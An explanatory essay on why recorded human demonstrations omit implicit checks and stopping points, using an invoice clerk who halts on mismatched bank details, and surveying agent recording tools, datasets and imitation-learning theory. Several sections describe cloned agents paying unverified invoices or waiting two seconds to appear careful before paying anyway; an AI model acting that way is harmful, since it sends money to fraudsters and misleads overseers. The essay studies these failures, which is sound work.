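# Recovering the implicit checks and stopping points that human demonstrations omit

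## Demonstrations, checks and stopping points

Programming by demonstration means teaching a computer a task by performing it rather than writing out instructions. Researchers have pursued the idea since the mid-1980s (Vaughan, 2026, *Record and Replay*). In *Watch What I Do* (1993), Allen Cypher laid out a plan to capture what a user does and generalise it, so that people who cannot program could automate their own work. Henry Lieberman took it up again in *Your Wish Is My Command* (2001). The products fell well short of this plan because macro recorders stored literal clicks, and a replay failed if a dialogue box appeared in a slightly different place.

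AI agents, meaning language models that operate software on a person's behalf, cope with a moved button much better than macro recorders did, and this has revived the idea of automating tasks from recorded demonstrations. But agents share a second weakness with macro recorders. A recording shows what a person did, but seldom what she looked at to make sure it was safe to continue, or what would have made her stop.

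### The invoice clerk

Suppose a clerk pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month. A screen recording of one payment shows her opening the invoice, opening the matching order, entering the amount and pressing Pay. Before pressing Pay, she also compares the bank details on the invoice with those in the company's supplier record, which appear on the order page. The recording doesn't show this check because she does it at a glance, without clicking. If the details differ, as they do on 2% of invoices, or 20 a month, she stops without paying. Some of these invoices will come from suppliers that have changed banks, but others may come from fraudsters posing as suppliers, and she can't tell which from the screen.

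Her recorded payment is a *demonstration*, a person's recorded performance of a task, meant for a learner to copy. It produces a *trace*, the ordered record of observations (here, screen images) and actions (here, clicks and keystrokes). An agent's run also produces a trace.

A *check* is an act of getting or comparing information whose result decides whether, or how, the work goes on. If the clerk glances at the supplier's logo on her way to the amount box, that is not a check, because the glance doesn't affect what she does next. Her comparison of the bank details is a check, and it is an *implicit check* because it leaves no explicit mark in the trace. If the payment software made her tick a box labelled "bank details verified", the same check would be explicit, although the tick would prove only that someone ticked the box.

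A *stopping point* is a place in a procedure where the person would end, pause or hand over the work if a condition held. Because the stop is conditional, the clerk's stopping point exists on all 1,000 invoices, including the 980 she pays without hesitating. The *trigger* is the fact that, once noticed, should make the worker or agent stop, in this case the mismatch between the two sets of details. A trigger is there whether or not anyone looks for it, and the check is how the clerk notices it. She can fail by skipping the comparison, or by making it, seeing the mismatch and paying anyway.

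Pressing Pay is a *commit action*, an action that changes the world and is hard to undo. She can reverse the first three steps by closing a window. Comparing the bank details after the fourth step might help the company try to recover its money, but it would be too late to stop the payment.

An agent that copied only the four visible steps would pay all 1,000 invoices, matching the clerk on 980 of them. The other 20 are *missed stops*, where the agent continues although a trigger is present. An agent that refused every invoice would have no missed stops but 980 *false stops*, where it stops although no trigger is present. The first agent is 98% accurate, but that figure doesn't distinguish missed stops from false stops, and each of its 20 errors sends money to an account that nobody has confirmed.

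### When checks happen, and how work ends

Checks fall at different times. Some come before the work starts, such as checking whether the company has already paid the invoice and whether the invoice is addressed to this company. Others come during the work, such as comparing bank details or comparing the amount with the order. Others come before the person declares the work done. After pressing Pay, the clerk might look at the list of outgoing payments to see that the money left once and in the right amount. An agent can be careful at one of these times and careless at another. For example, checking the outgoing payments can confirm that the money went out as instructed, but not that the account was the supplier's rather than a fraudster's.

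Work also stops in different ways. The clerk can finish it, with the payment on the list. She can abandon it, for example by closing an invoice that duplicates one from last week, which needs no further action. Or she can hand it to someone else, as she should when bank details don't match, so that a colleague can ring the supplier on a number the company already holds. In a trace these endings may look much alike, because the clicks stop in each of them. An agent that had learned to close duplicates, and treated a mismatch the same way, would avoid the bad payment but leave an honest supplier unpaid without telling anyone.

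### Two ways to learn from a recording

One way is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model on the traces to predict the demonstrator's next action from what was recorded so far. The model gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts its parameters to maximise the sum of log p(a | h) over all recorded moments, where h is everything in the trace up to a given moment and a is the action the person took next. In the invoice task, the recorded action after the clerk types the amount is "press Pay", so training pushes up the probability of Pay at that moment. The comparison of bank details is not a recorded action, so it contributes no term to the sum. If the screen images show both sets of details, a model could in principle learn to press Pay only when they match, but it would need recordings in which they did not.

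The other way is to leave the model unchanged and give it written instructions. A *skill file* is a set of such instructions, often drafted from a recording, that an agent reads before doing a task. In the format used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a skill is a folder with at least one text file, skill.md. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, that file opens with a name and a description of at most 200 characters, which Claude uses to decide whether the skill applies to the task. Claude reads the rest of the file only if it needs to. The folder may also hold reference files and scripts, which Claude opens when they seem relevant.

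A person can read a skill file, see that it has no line about bank details, and add one. They can't do this with a cloned model, which has no written instructions to inspect. The line's location also matters, because Claude sees a stopping rule whenever it reads the body of the skill file, but sees one in a reference file for "special cases" only if it opens that file. It may have no reason to do so until it has noticed that the case is special, which the check was supposed to help it do.

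### Record & Replay and "Record a skill"

The two best-known AI companies now sell tools that draft skill files from recordings. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. According to its *Release notes* (2026), on 18 December 2025 it published the format as an open standard and announced a "Record a workflow" function for its browser extension, aimed at repetitive tasks. The 2026 tools also cover the rest of the desktop.

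OpenAI released Record & Replay, a feature of its Codex app for Macs, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes recommend it for stable, repeatable workflows that are "easier to show than describe". The user starts a recording, does the task and stops the recording. Codex then drafts a skill from the captured actions and window contents, which OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* calls "inspectable" and "editable". The examples there are an expense report and a request for time off. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Record & Replay*, adds booking a parking space and publishing a video, among others. Most of these tasks are easy to correct if they go wrong, although publishing a video is surely a commit action.

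According to the guide, a drafted skill explains when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. Verification is a check before declaring the work done, and the explanation of when to use the skill could include a check before starting. The list doesn't include conditions for stopping partway through. A draft may still contain them among its steps, but the user has to make sure it does. OpenAI advises users to refine the skill after recording to call out "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points.

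That is sound advice, but the grouping is odd. A naming convention is a preference, and an agent that gets it wrong produces an untidy folder. Refusing to pay an account that does not match the supplier record matters far more, and a user who checks a draft for preferences could easily miss it.

When the user later asks Codex to run the skill, it can work through the screen as the person did, or use browser actions or installed plugins. The clerk's check depended on an order page that showed the supplier record. An agent that sends the payment through a plugin may never load that page, so looking carefully at the screen would not help. The skill would have to include the comparison as an explicit step, along with where to find both sets of details.

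Anthropic's counterpart, "Record a skill", arrived about a month later. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported its rollout on 21 July, under the name "Teach Claude a skill", and suggested using it to organise invoices in a spreadsheet. The feature is part of Cowork, the section of the Claude desktop app for office work, and runs only on Macs. It records the screen, clicks and typing, as well as speech if the user leaves the microphone on. Claude then proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, and the user can read the text before saving it.

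The important difference is that Anthropic tells users to talk as they work, because speech can supply what the screen cannot, such as "why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". OpenAI suggests adding the missing material in writing afterwards, while Anthropic wants it spoken at the moment of choice, when the clerk is looking at the bank details. Speaking at that moment seems likelier to catch a habit that she would not think of listing later, but it still depends on her saying the right things. One user who replied to OpenAI's announcement on the company's forum observed that spoken commentary often amounts to "I click here, then there", which helps neither an AI nor a human.

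Anthropic's tool can record for about ten minutes. When the time is up, the app sends Claude whatever it has captured, just as if the user had clicked "Done". A trace may therefore end because the work was finished or only because the recording reached its time limit. Anthropic also discards the video and audio once Claude has reviewed them, and keeps a set of screenshots. If the clerk mentioned the bank details aloud and the drafted skill left them out, nobody can check the recording to find out.

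Both companies also tell users to keep sensitive information out of recordings. This is sensible for passwords but causes a problem for the invoice task, because a cautious clerk might well consider a supplier's bank details sensitive and choose a demonstration that keeps them off the screen. The recording would then omit the information she compares in her check.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

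Meta set out to gather recordings on a far larger scale, from people doing their jobs. In April 2026 it told staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a tool that logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of US-based employees. According to a Reuters report carried in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), the tool ran on a list of work-related apps and websites and took occasional snapshots of the screen for context. Its stated purpose was to help Meta's models with things they still had trouble with, like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and clicks and keystrokes are about the right data for that modest goal.

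In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a more ambitious plan in which agents would "primarily do the work" while staff direct and review them, and agents could see where a person had felt the need to intervene. A company spokesman confirmed that MCI data would be among the inputs. Interventions would be valuable data on stopping because halting an agent visibly marks the moment a person notices something wrong, whereas logs of people working alone have no such marker.

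Logs of ordinary work have one advantage over a demonstration made on purpose. Someone recording a ten-minute example will probably choose an invoice that goes through, whereas a month of logs from the clerk's computer would include all 20 on which she stopped. But with only occasional snapshots and no narration, the logs might show her opening an invoice, opening an order and closing both windows, with no sign of the mismatch that made her stop.

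The programme ran into privacy problems before anyone outside Meta could learn how useful such data were. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. In June Meta let them pause the logging for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. On 22 June it announced that it was pausing the whole programme after an employee filed a high-priority incident report. The collected data, including private conversations and performance information, had been open to all Meta staff. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), which again republishes Reuters, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta had no indication that its employees had accessed the data improperly.

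The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which relayed reporting by Business Insider. Meta described it as suspended rather than cancelled and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not said how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them.

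## How checks and stops drop out of a recording

The clerk's comparison of bank details can drop out at six points between her desk and a trained agent. At some of these points, it drops out because she works the way people normally do. At the last point, a dataset builder removes it while cleaning the data.

### Checks that leave no mark

Looking at a screen produces no click or keystroke. *Incorporating the User Attention in User Interface Logs* (Martínez-Rojas, Jiménez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an invented example from a bank. An employee opens a mortgage application and reads the customer's debt-to-income ratio. If the ratio is below a threshold, she pre-approves the application. If not, she rejects it and emails the customer the reason. An ordinary interface log, a timed list of mouse and keyboard events, contains the approval or the email but not the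 ratio, because she never clicks on it.

Their remedy is an eye tracker, which logs the screen coordinates where the employee looks. Software discards small eye movements (in the example, anything under 5% of the screen's width or height), merges the rest into the interface log, and keeps only the screen elements she looked at. This leaves four fields: an email address, a date, $170,000 and a percentage. An analyst can work out from the merged log that she rejects applications above 35%.

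Screenshots are an easier remedy, but most recorders take them only in response to events. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns recordings of people using software into skill files. Its recorder takes still images around clicks, drags, completed scrolls, keyboard shortcuts and similar events, and it can reject a frame in which too little has changed. A clerk who compares two account numbers by reading them triggers no screenshot. The recorder also keeps video, which may show the numbers, but nothing in the video marks when she compared them.

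Preparing the data for training can remove more detail. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentNet, which contains 22,625 computer tasks that people recorded on their own machines. They keep only the start and end of each mouse movement, so if the clerk runs the cursor along an account number as she reads it, the path is lost. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to sparse screenshots for a similar reason. They released about 55 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, covering roughly 10,000 tasks, with every click and keystroke timed to the millisecond. Such a recording would preserve the clerk's pauses and cursor movements, but not where she looked.

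Second, even with a perfect recording of the screen, a check that passes doesn't change what the employee does next. In the mortgage example, a failed check leads to an email, but an employee whose check passes clicks "approve", just as one who had never looked at the ratio would.

This remains true when the check takes a few clicks. Suppose the clerk opens the supplier's record in a second window, reads it and closes it again. The payment form looks the same as before, and she carries on. Wang and colleagues use a language model to compare the screenshots before and after each step, and their training ignores any step that the model judges incorrect or redundant. They don't say how it treats lookups like this, but it could easily judge them redundant because they leave the form unchanged.

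### Cases that never reach the recording

People who deliberately record a task choose a case that works. Sometimes the definition of a demonstration requires this. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that consult demonstrations while they work, defines a demonstration as "a recorded successful desktop execution". Nayak and colleagues asked experts to design tasks that they would perform at work, and made sure that each task was well defined. This is a good way to get realistic tasks, but an expert showing how to pay an invoice is unlikely to invent a fraudulent one.

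Rules about length have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues wanted complex work, so they asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. If a clerk opens an invoice, sees that the company paid it last week, and closes it, she has made a correct and useful decision, but the dataset would exclude it because it took only two clicks.

Other checks happen away from the computer, by phone, on paper or in conversation. Martínez-Rojas (2025) explains in *Automate It All! Revamping the Outsourcing Industry* that outsourcing companies often work on a client's systems through a remote desktop, which sends them only a picture of the screen. A recorder on their side can therefore capture only clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. If the clerk's colleague phones a supplier to confirm its new account, the recording shows an idle screen followed by a payment, and a learner could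 wrongly conclude that waiting makes a mismatched invoice safe to pay.

A recording does keep conversation that takes place in the software. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained web agents on runs in which asking the user a question is an action, so the trace includes both the question and the answer. Office software has no equivalent action for asking a colleague in person. In one run, the agent is filling in a performance review and reaches a required box about how the employee could improve. The user has not mentioned this, so the agent asks and enters the reply word for word. Of the 8,505 form-filling runs in their collection, 71% contain at least one question.

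Abandoned cases are the fifth loss. AgentNet's format can record them, since each trace ends with an action marked "success" or "failure". But contributors review and submit their own recordings, and someone who gave up halfway has little reason to submit one.

The Fara-1.5 pipeline automatically discards some stops. While the agent works on a live website, a language model checks each question the agent is about to ask the simulated user. If the question concerns a real checkout, a final booking step, a real login or any other side effect on a forbidden list, the pipeline halts the run and discards it. This prevents the agent from making a real purchase if the simulated user says yes, but it also excludes from the training set any live-site run in which the agent paused to ask before a purchase, as a careful person would. Awadallah and colleagues compensate with six sandboxed imitations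 of websites, where purchases and sent emails do no harm.

### What dataset builders remove

WorkDemo-350, the dataset that accompanies *Work2Skill*, contains 350 human demonstrations totaling about eight and a half hours. There are 64 from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office tasks, and 286 from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of general computer tasks. The builders first excluded infeasible tasks, for which nobody could complete a valid demonstration. They then reviewed the recordings and discarded any that were incomplete, omitted key operations or ended in the wrong state.

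Each rule is reasonable for a collection meant to show how to do things, but together they exclude almost every demonstration in which someone discovers partway through that the task can't or shouldn't be done.

Some checks do remain. The demonstrators verified the final state of their work, and the instructions for drafting skills from the recordings require the model to retain stop conditions and visible completion checks. A few tasks end in a stop. One asks the agent to take a tax return as far as the review page without submitting it. The clerk's stop depends on what she finds, but this one is part of the request and applies whatever the return contains, so an agent can obey it without checking anything.

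The Fara-1.5 data show what a careful builder selects for, but because they are synthetic, they can't show what happens to a human's checks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempts each task while another language model plays the user, and a run enters the training set only if it passes three filters.

On live websites, the correctness filter uses language models to write a rubric for the task and score the run against it step by step. A run must score at least 0.8 out of 1 to pass. On the sandboxed sites, if the task was to change something, software compares the database before and after the run, and a model judges whether the run made only the intended change. If the task was to find something out, the filter compares the final answer with a reference. The database comparison can't detect a check that passed, because a run that compared the bank details would leave the same payment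 in the database as one that didn't. A run that stopped would leave no payment, and would fail unless the task's author had planned for that.

The efficiency filter is a language model that rates each run from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps runs rated 4 or 5. Awadallah and colleagues want to remove redundant clicks, unnecessary navigation and "repeated state-checks", because an agent that imitates these will be correct but slow. The stated target is repetition, so a first look at the bank details shouldn't count against a run. A second look just before a payment seems the useful check most likely to be removed, and it is worth having if the page might have changed. The researchers neither print the filter's prompt nor audit the rejected runs for useful checks, so we don't know whether or how often the filter removes them.

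The third filter protects stops. It concerns critical points, where the agent should consult the user before acting, and it classifies each task by three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the user authorised the irreversible action, if there is one?
- Has the user specified the task fully?
- Has the user supplied the personal information that the task requires?

The answers list eight types of task, each with an expected behaviour, and the filter rejects runs that cross a critical point without approval. This preserves many pauses that filtering for success alone might discard. The task generator also deliberately includes some impossible tasks, which WorkDemo-350 does not.

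Still, none of the three questions covers the clerk's case. Her employer has authorised the payment, the task is fully specified and she has all the information she needs, but two pieces of that information conflict. When the answer to all three questions is yes, the agent is expected to fill in the form and submit it, with no pause required. The researchers' list of agent errors includes stopping at a critical point after the user has given permission, so a run that paused over mismatched bank details might count as a mistake.

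Builders who start from tutorial videos are tempted to fill the gaps by guessing. *CUA-Master* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting reusable abilities from tasks and agents' runs, which tells the model to take verification conditions only from the supplied test: "Do not invent checks". This guards against made-up safeguards that nobody uses, but it also means the model won't add a check that the test lacks.

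### Why more recordings do not help

Collecting more data doesn't close this gap, for a reason that takes only a few lines of algebra to explain.

A policy is a rule that gives p(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. Call the clerk's policy C, for "checks", and a policy that never compares bank details U, for "unchecked". When the details match, both do the same visible things, so C(a | h) = U(a | h) for every action and every such history. The probability that a policy assigns to a whole sequence of recorded actions is the product of these terms:

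P(actions | policy) = p(a₁ | h₁) × p(a₂ | h₂) × … × p(aₙ | hₙ)

If every recorded invoice had matching details, each term for C equals the corresponding term for U, so the two products are also equal. The ratio of the two probabilities, which measures how strongly the recordings favour one policy over the other, is therefore exactly 1.

| Invoices per month | Clerk (C) | Unchecked policy (U) | Recorded? |
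|---|---|---|---|
| 980 with matching details | pays | pays | yes |
| 20 with different details | stops | pays | no |

The 980 recorded payments therefore fit both policies perfectly. Ten years of recording would yield 117,600 payments, and the ratio would still be 1. The policies differ only on the other 20 invoices a month, which an agent that has learned U wrongly pays.

The argument holds only if the check leaves no mark in the trace and every recorded case passed it. Many policies besides U then fit the recordings. A policy that compares bank details only on invoices above $10,000 also fits all 980 payments, as does one that stops whenever the supplier's name begins with Q, provided no such supplier appears in the recordings.

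By Bayes' rule, training on the recordings leaves the odds between C and U unchanged, so what an agent does with a mismatched invoice depends on the odds it started with. A language model may start with better odds than an untrained network because its earlier training included text about invoice fraud.

Testing on held-out recordings, the usual safeguard in machine learning, fails for the same reason. If the builder sets aside 98 of the payments and tests the agent on them, C and U get the same score. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports the same problem in robot arms. Some policies trained on human demonstrations failed because the arm never started moving. Held-out demonstrations couldn't reveal this failure, since the human demonstrator always moved. Staying still even scored well at the start of each untrimmed recording, where the arm was correctly idle.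 When the researchers cut those idle openings, scores on held-out data became slightly worse, while success on the real task rose from 5% to 49%.

That result also shows why builders cut pauses, often with good reason. But the experiment covered only the pause at the start of a recording, and a pause in the middle may be the only sign that somebody was checking.

### What can break the tie

A stopped case is the most direct evidence for telling C and U apart, because they give it very different probabilities. Suppose a clerk who never checked would still close one invoice in a hundred without paying, because of a slip or an interruption. A single recorded stop on a mismatched invoice then has a probability of about 0.01 under U and nearly 1 under C, which favours checking by roughly 100 to 1. Two independent stops favour it by roughly 10,000 to 1. These ratios hold only if the mismatch is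 visible in the recording and a deliberate stop looks different from a recording that merely ended.

A stop shows that the clerk checks something, but it may not show what. The stopped invoice might also be the largest of the month or the first from a new supplier. *Analyzing Variable Human Actions for Robotic Process Automation* (2022) describes a similar problem in interface logs. People vary how they handle cases according to some hidden rule, and the logs generally contain too little data to identify it. Martínez-Rojas tries to recover such rules by training decision trees on the choices people made at each decision point. Each tree is a sequence of simple questions about what was on the screen. The method needs examples of each choice, and it becomes less reliable when several conditions overlap or when the software misreads a complicated screen.

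Outside base rates can help reveal a check even when no stop was recorded. If 2% of incoming invoices are known to have mismatched details and none of the paid ones do, somebody is probably catching them. The algebra above doesn't rule out this inference, because it relies on how cases were selected into the file, whereas behaviour cloning takes the cases as given. The inference assumes that the 2% is right for this clerk's invoices and that a mismatch would show up in the recordings. Crediting the clerk also assumes that nobody else removed the bad cases. If a dataset builder discarded them, or a colleague caught them before they reached her desk, we can't infer anything from their absence about what the clerk does.

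The visible effort of checking is another clue. If the clerk opens the supplier's record before each payment, her traces show three clicks and several seconds that are missing from those of someone who doesn't. An observer who assumes that she isn't wasting her time can infer that the record matters to her decision. An efficiency filter is likely to remove these steps because it treats effort with no visible result as waste, so this evidence is most useful before anyone has cleaned the data.

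Timing and gaze can reveal checks that involve no clicks. A two-second pause before Pay fits C better than U, provided that the clerk was reading during it. Gaze data are more specific, but Martínez-Rojas and colleagues have to assume that what an employee looks at is what matters to her decision, and people look at many things that don't matter. Gaze also doesn't reveal the threshold. In the mortgage example, the eye tracker could show that the employee read the percentage, but an analyst also needed applications that she had rejected to place the limit at 35%.

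Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop* that an ordinary imitator must choose an action in every situation, even when its demonstrations are uninformative, and they let it stop instead. Their algorithm guarantees that the learner rarely stops in the setting where it trained, and that in a new setting it does little worse than the expert before it stops. The algorithm also needs recordings of the situations the same expert passed through in the new setting, but not of her actions. If the company changed its payment software, for instance, somebody would have to record the clerk's screens in the new system. The resulting stops mark the limits of what the learner can copy reliably, which may not match the clerk's own reasons for stopping.

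The remaining options require going back to the expert. One is to ask her what she checks. This assumes that she knows and remembers to mention it, but experts often leave out steps that have become habits. Another is to plant a fault, such as an invoice with one digit of the account number changed, and watch whether she stops. C and U predict opposite actions on that invoice, so her response can distinguish between them within a minute, which ten years of successful payments could not do. This test assumes that she treats the planted invoice as she would a real one, and that whoever planted it already suspected that bank details were worth checking.

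## What a learner copies when the checks are missing

Behaviour cloning scores a policy by how well it agrees with the recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the simplest version of the loss as the share of recorded moments at which the policy would have acted differently from the expert:

L(π) = (1 / nT) × Σ 1[π(h) ≠ a]

Here n is the number of recordings and T is the number of steps in each. The bracket equals 1 if the policy's action after history h differs from the recorded action a, and 0 otherwise. The sum of log probabilities described earlier is a smoother measure of how closely the policy matches the recordings.

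The unchecked policy U fits all 980 recorded payments, so its loss is zero. That is enough only while the agent stays in situations the recordings cover, and it can end up in others by making a mistake or by receiving a kind of invoice that nobody recorded.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent chooses the wrong action with probability e at each of a task's T steps. If the steps were separate, like quiz questions, it would get eT of them wrong on average. But in a procedure, a wrong action changes what the agent sees next. If it opens the wrong order, it sees a screen that the clerk never saw while paying this invoice, so the recordings contain no example for it to follow.

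*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the worst case, in which an agent that errs once never finds its way back. The probability that its first error comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and all T − t + 1 steps from there on are wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, T

Because (1 − e)^(t−1) is never more than 1, this is at most eT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. With an error rate of 1%, a 20-step task has about 2 wrong steps on average instead of 0.2, and a 40-step task has 7.2 instead of 0.4.

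Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a learner with error rate e on the situations the expert visits falls short of the expert by at most order eT² over T steps. They also constructed a three-state task in which the shortfall is that large. Foster and colleagues later showed that the shortfall from copying a consistent expert grows only in proportion to T if the learner uses one policy for every step, as a neural network normally does, and trains on log probabilities. When they cloned experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the shortfall as a share of the available reward.

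Their proof assumes that the learner could in principle represent the expert's policy. This assumption fails when a check is missing. If the clerk stops because of bank details that the trace omits, no network, however large, can reproduce what she does from the trace alone. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts such cases in its "hard" regime when the learner can also reach situations that the expert never visits. It argues that errors of order eT² are unavoidable in this regime unless the learner can go back to the demonstrator.

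Checks also limit the damage an error does. A clerk who mistypes an amount notices when she compares it with the order, and loses a few seconds. Foster and colleagues measure this damage with a recoverability parameter, the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The parameter is small for a mistyped amount and large for a commit action such as paying a fraudster.

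The invoice task has only four visible steps, so compounding is a minor concern. The bound doesn't account for the mismatched invoices, because U makes no errors on the recorded cases, which makes both e and the predicted loss zero. That prediction holds only if the agent's invoices come from the same mix as the recorded ones, and a dataset without stopped cases violates this condition before the agent makes any mistakes.

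### Causal confusion

An agent that has never learned to compare bank details must still decide when to press Pay, and it will use whatever predicts that press in the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which introduced the term *causal confusion*, describes how a cloned policy can come to depend on something that merely accompanies the expert's action.

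"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the network has braked. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

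To test the idea, they trained pairs of networks on five control tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, hopping on one simulated leg, and three Atari games. The networks in each pair had the same design and demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. Both learned to predict held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when they acted for themselves, the network with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, it played worse than the other network even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

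They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and others, who trained cars to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions improved predictions of held-out driving (lower perplexity is better) and made the actual driving much worse:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
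| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

More input hurt because consecutive actions are usually the same. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so repeating the previous action predicts most recorded actions correctly. This fails when the driver changes what she is doing, but those moments are a small share of the data. On the road, the previous action is the network's own instead of the recorded driver's, so one mistake leads to another. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

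The clerk's pause could mislead an agent in much the same way. Suppose she compares the two sets of bank details for two seconds and then pays. If the recording includes timing, it shows a two-second pause before every payment, and an agent can fit the data with the rule "press Pay once the screen has been still for two seconds". But the comparison causes both the pause and the payment. If the details didn't match, an agent following this rule would still wait two seconds, appearing to check carefully, and then pay. It might also pay because a slow network had frozen the screen.

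On the hill-climbing task, de Haan and colleagues tested whether a builder could discover the mistake from the recordings. They measured how much information each input added about the expert's next action, given the previous state and action. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the irrelevant input added 0.027. The method failed because the previous state and action already determined most of the current state, so the real causes could add almost nothing.

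Their remedy was to intervene. They trained one network that could act on any subset of the inputs, then tried different subsets on the task and kept those that earned the most reward. On the two simpler tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. They also asked the expert what to do when the subsets disagreed, which helped on those tasks but not in the Atari games. For the clerk, an intervention might mean freezing her screen for five seconds on a mismatched invoice. She would still refuse to pay, which would show that the pause doesn't cause her to pay. But this kind of search can choose only among inputs the learner has, so it can't find bank details that were never on the screen.

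Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. The learner in these experiments could see everything relevant, so cloning would have found the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent the expert. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited model, and say the problem gets worse because the learner's actions affect its later inputs. This seems right for the brake light, where recordings of more varied driving would help. But they agree that a cause the learner can't see would harm the learned policy even with unlimited data.

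### Facts that only the expert can see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study a student that copies a better-informed teacher. They use *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy the student can make. They prove that, for each thing the student can observe, perfect training gives it the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look like that to the student:

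π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | the student observes o]

Recording the clerk's stops gains nothing if the agent can't tell which invoices they belong to. Suppose somebody records all 1,000 invoices, including the 20 on which she stops, but the bank details are off the screen. The invoices then all look alike to the agent, and the clerk pays 98% of them. If the agent reproduces her frequencies, it will pay each invoice with probability 0.98, so on average it will pay 19.6 of the 20 mismatched invoices and refuse 19.6 of the 980 good ones. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it will pay all 1,000.

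Copying a teacher's average behavior can turn out worse than acting sensibly without the teacher's knowledge. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces several doors. One needs a long code and earns 1 point. The others open freely, but one earns 2 points and each of the rest loses 2. The teacher knows which door earns 2 and always opens it. With four doors, a student copying the teacher picks among the three free ones at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, although working out the code would have earned it 1. When Weihs and colleagues ran a version of this task, pure imitation scored −0.59. Their method, which imitated only where the student could reproduce the teacher's choice and learned from reward elsewhere, scored 1. For invoices, though, someone who knows which payments were wrong has to provide that reward.

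The size of the gap between what the teacher and student can see also matters. One grid-world experiment varied how far each could see while searching for a goal. Students did nearly as well as possible when they could see as far as the teacher, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

An expert who knows more than the learner may also never show it how to find things out. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the expert doesn't need to explore, so the demonstrations contain no exploration. For example, a clerk who has paid the same supplier for ten years may know its account number by heart. The learner would have to open the supplier's record to find the number, but the clerk's recordings never show that step.

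Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out which hidden facts matter to a learner and which are harmless. In their example, a drone filming motorway traffic from above records the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the brake lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified version there are two possible actions, and the right one depends on both the position and the light. The driver always chooses correctly, but for any given position the two actions are equally common in the footage. A clone that perfectly reproduces those frequencies therefore chooses at random and is right half the time.

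They prove that cloning can be guaranteed to match the expert's results if and only if the learner can observe a set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's choice and the outcome, other than the effect of the action itself. An unseen brake light violates this condition because it affects both what the driver does and whether that action is safe. If the light affected only the driver's choice, the learner could ignore it. Similarly, an agent doesn't need to know why the clerk pays small invoices first, provided the order makes no difference to the outcome. It does need the bank details, which determine both whether she pays and whether paying is a mistake. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to tasks with several decisions.

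This guarantee has to hold for every world that fits the assumed pattern of causes. Zhang and colleagues also show that the particular numbers in a dataset sometimes make imitation possible when the general condition fails. Still, a builder would do better to have the demonstrator work only from the screens that the agent will see. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) takes a similar approach with language-model agents. Its teacher is an AI with extra information, and the method keeps the teacher's advice close to what an agent without that information could plausibly do.

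### When a longer history helps

If the current screen doesn't show the bank details, one remedy is to give the agent its earlier screens as well. This works if the details were on the order page two steps ago and the recordings include mismatches. But the history also contains the agent's own actions, which can mislead it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on her games correctly learns that whichever box she opens contains the prize. When the model plays without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

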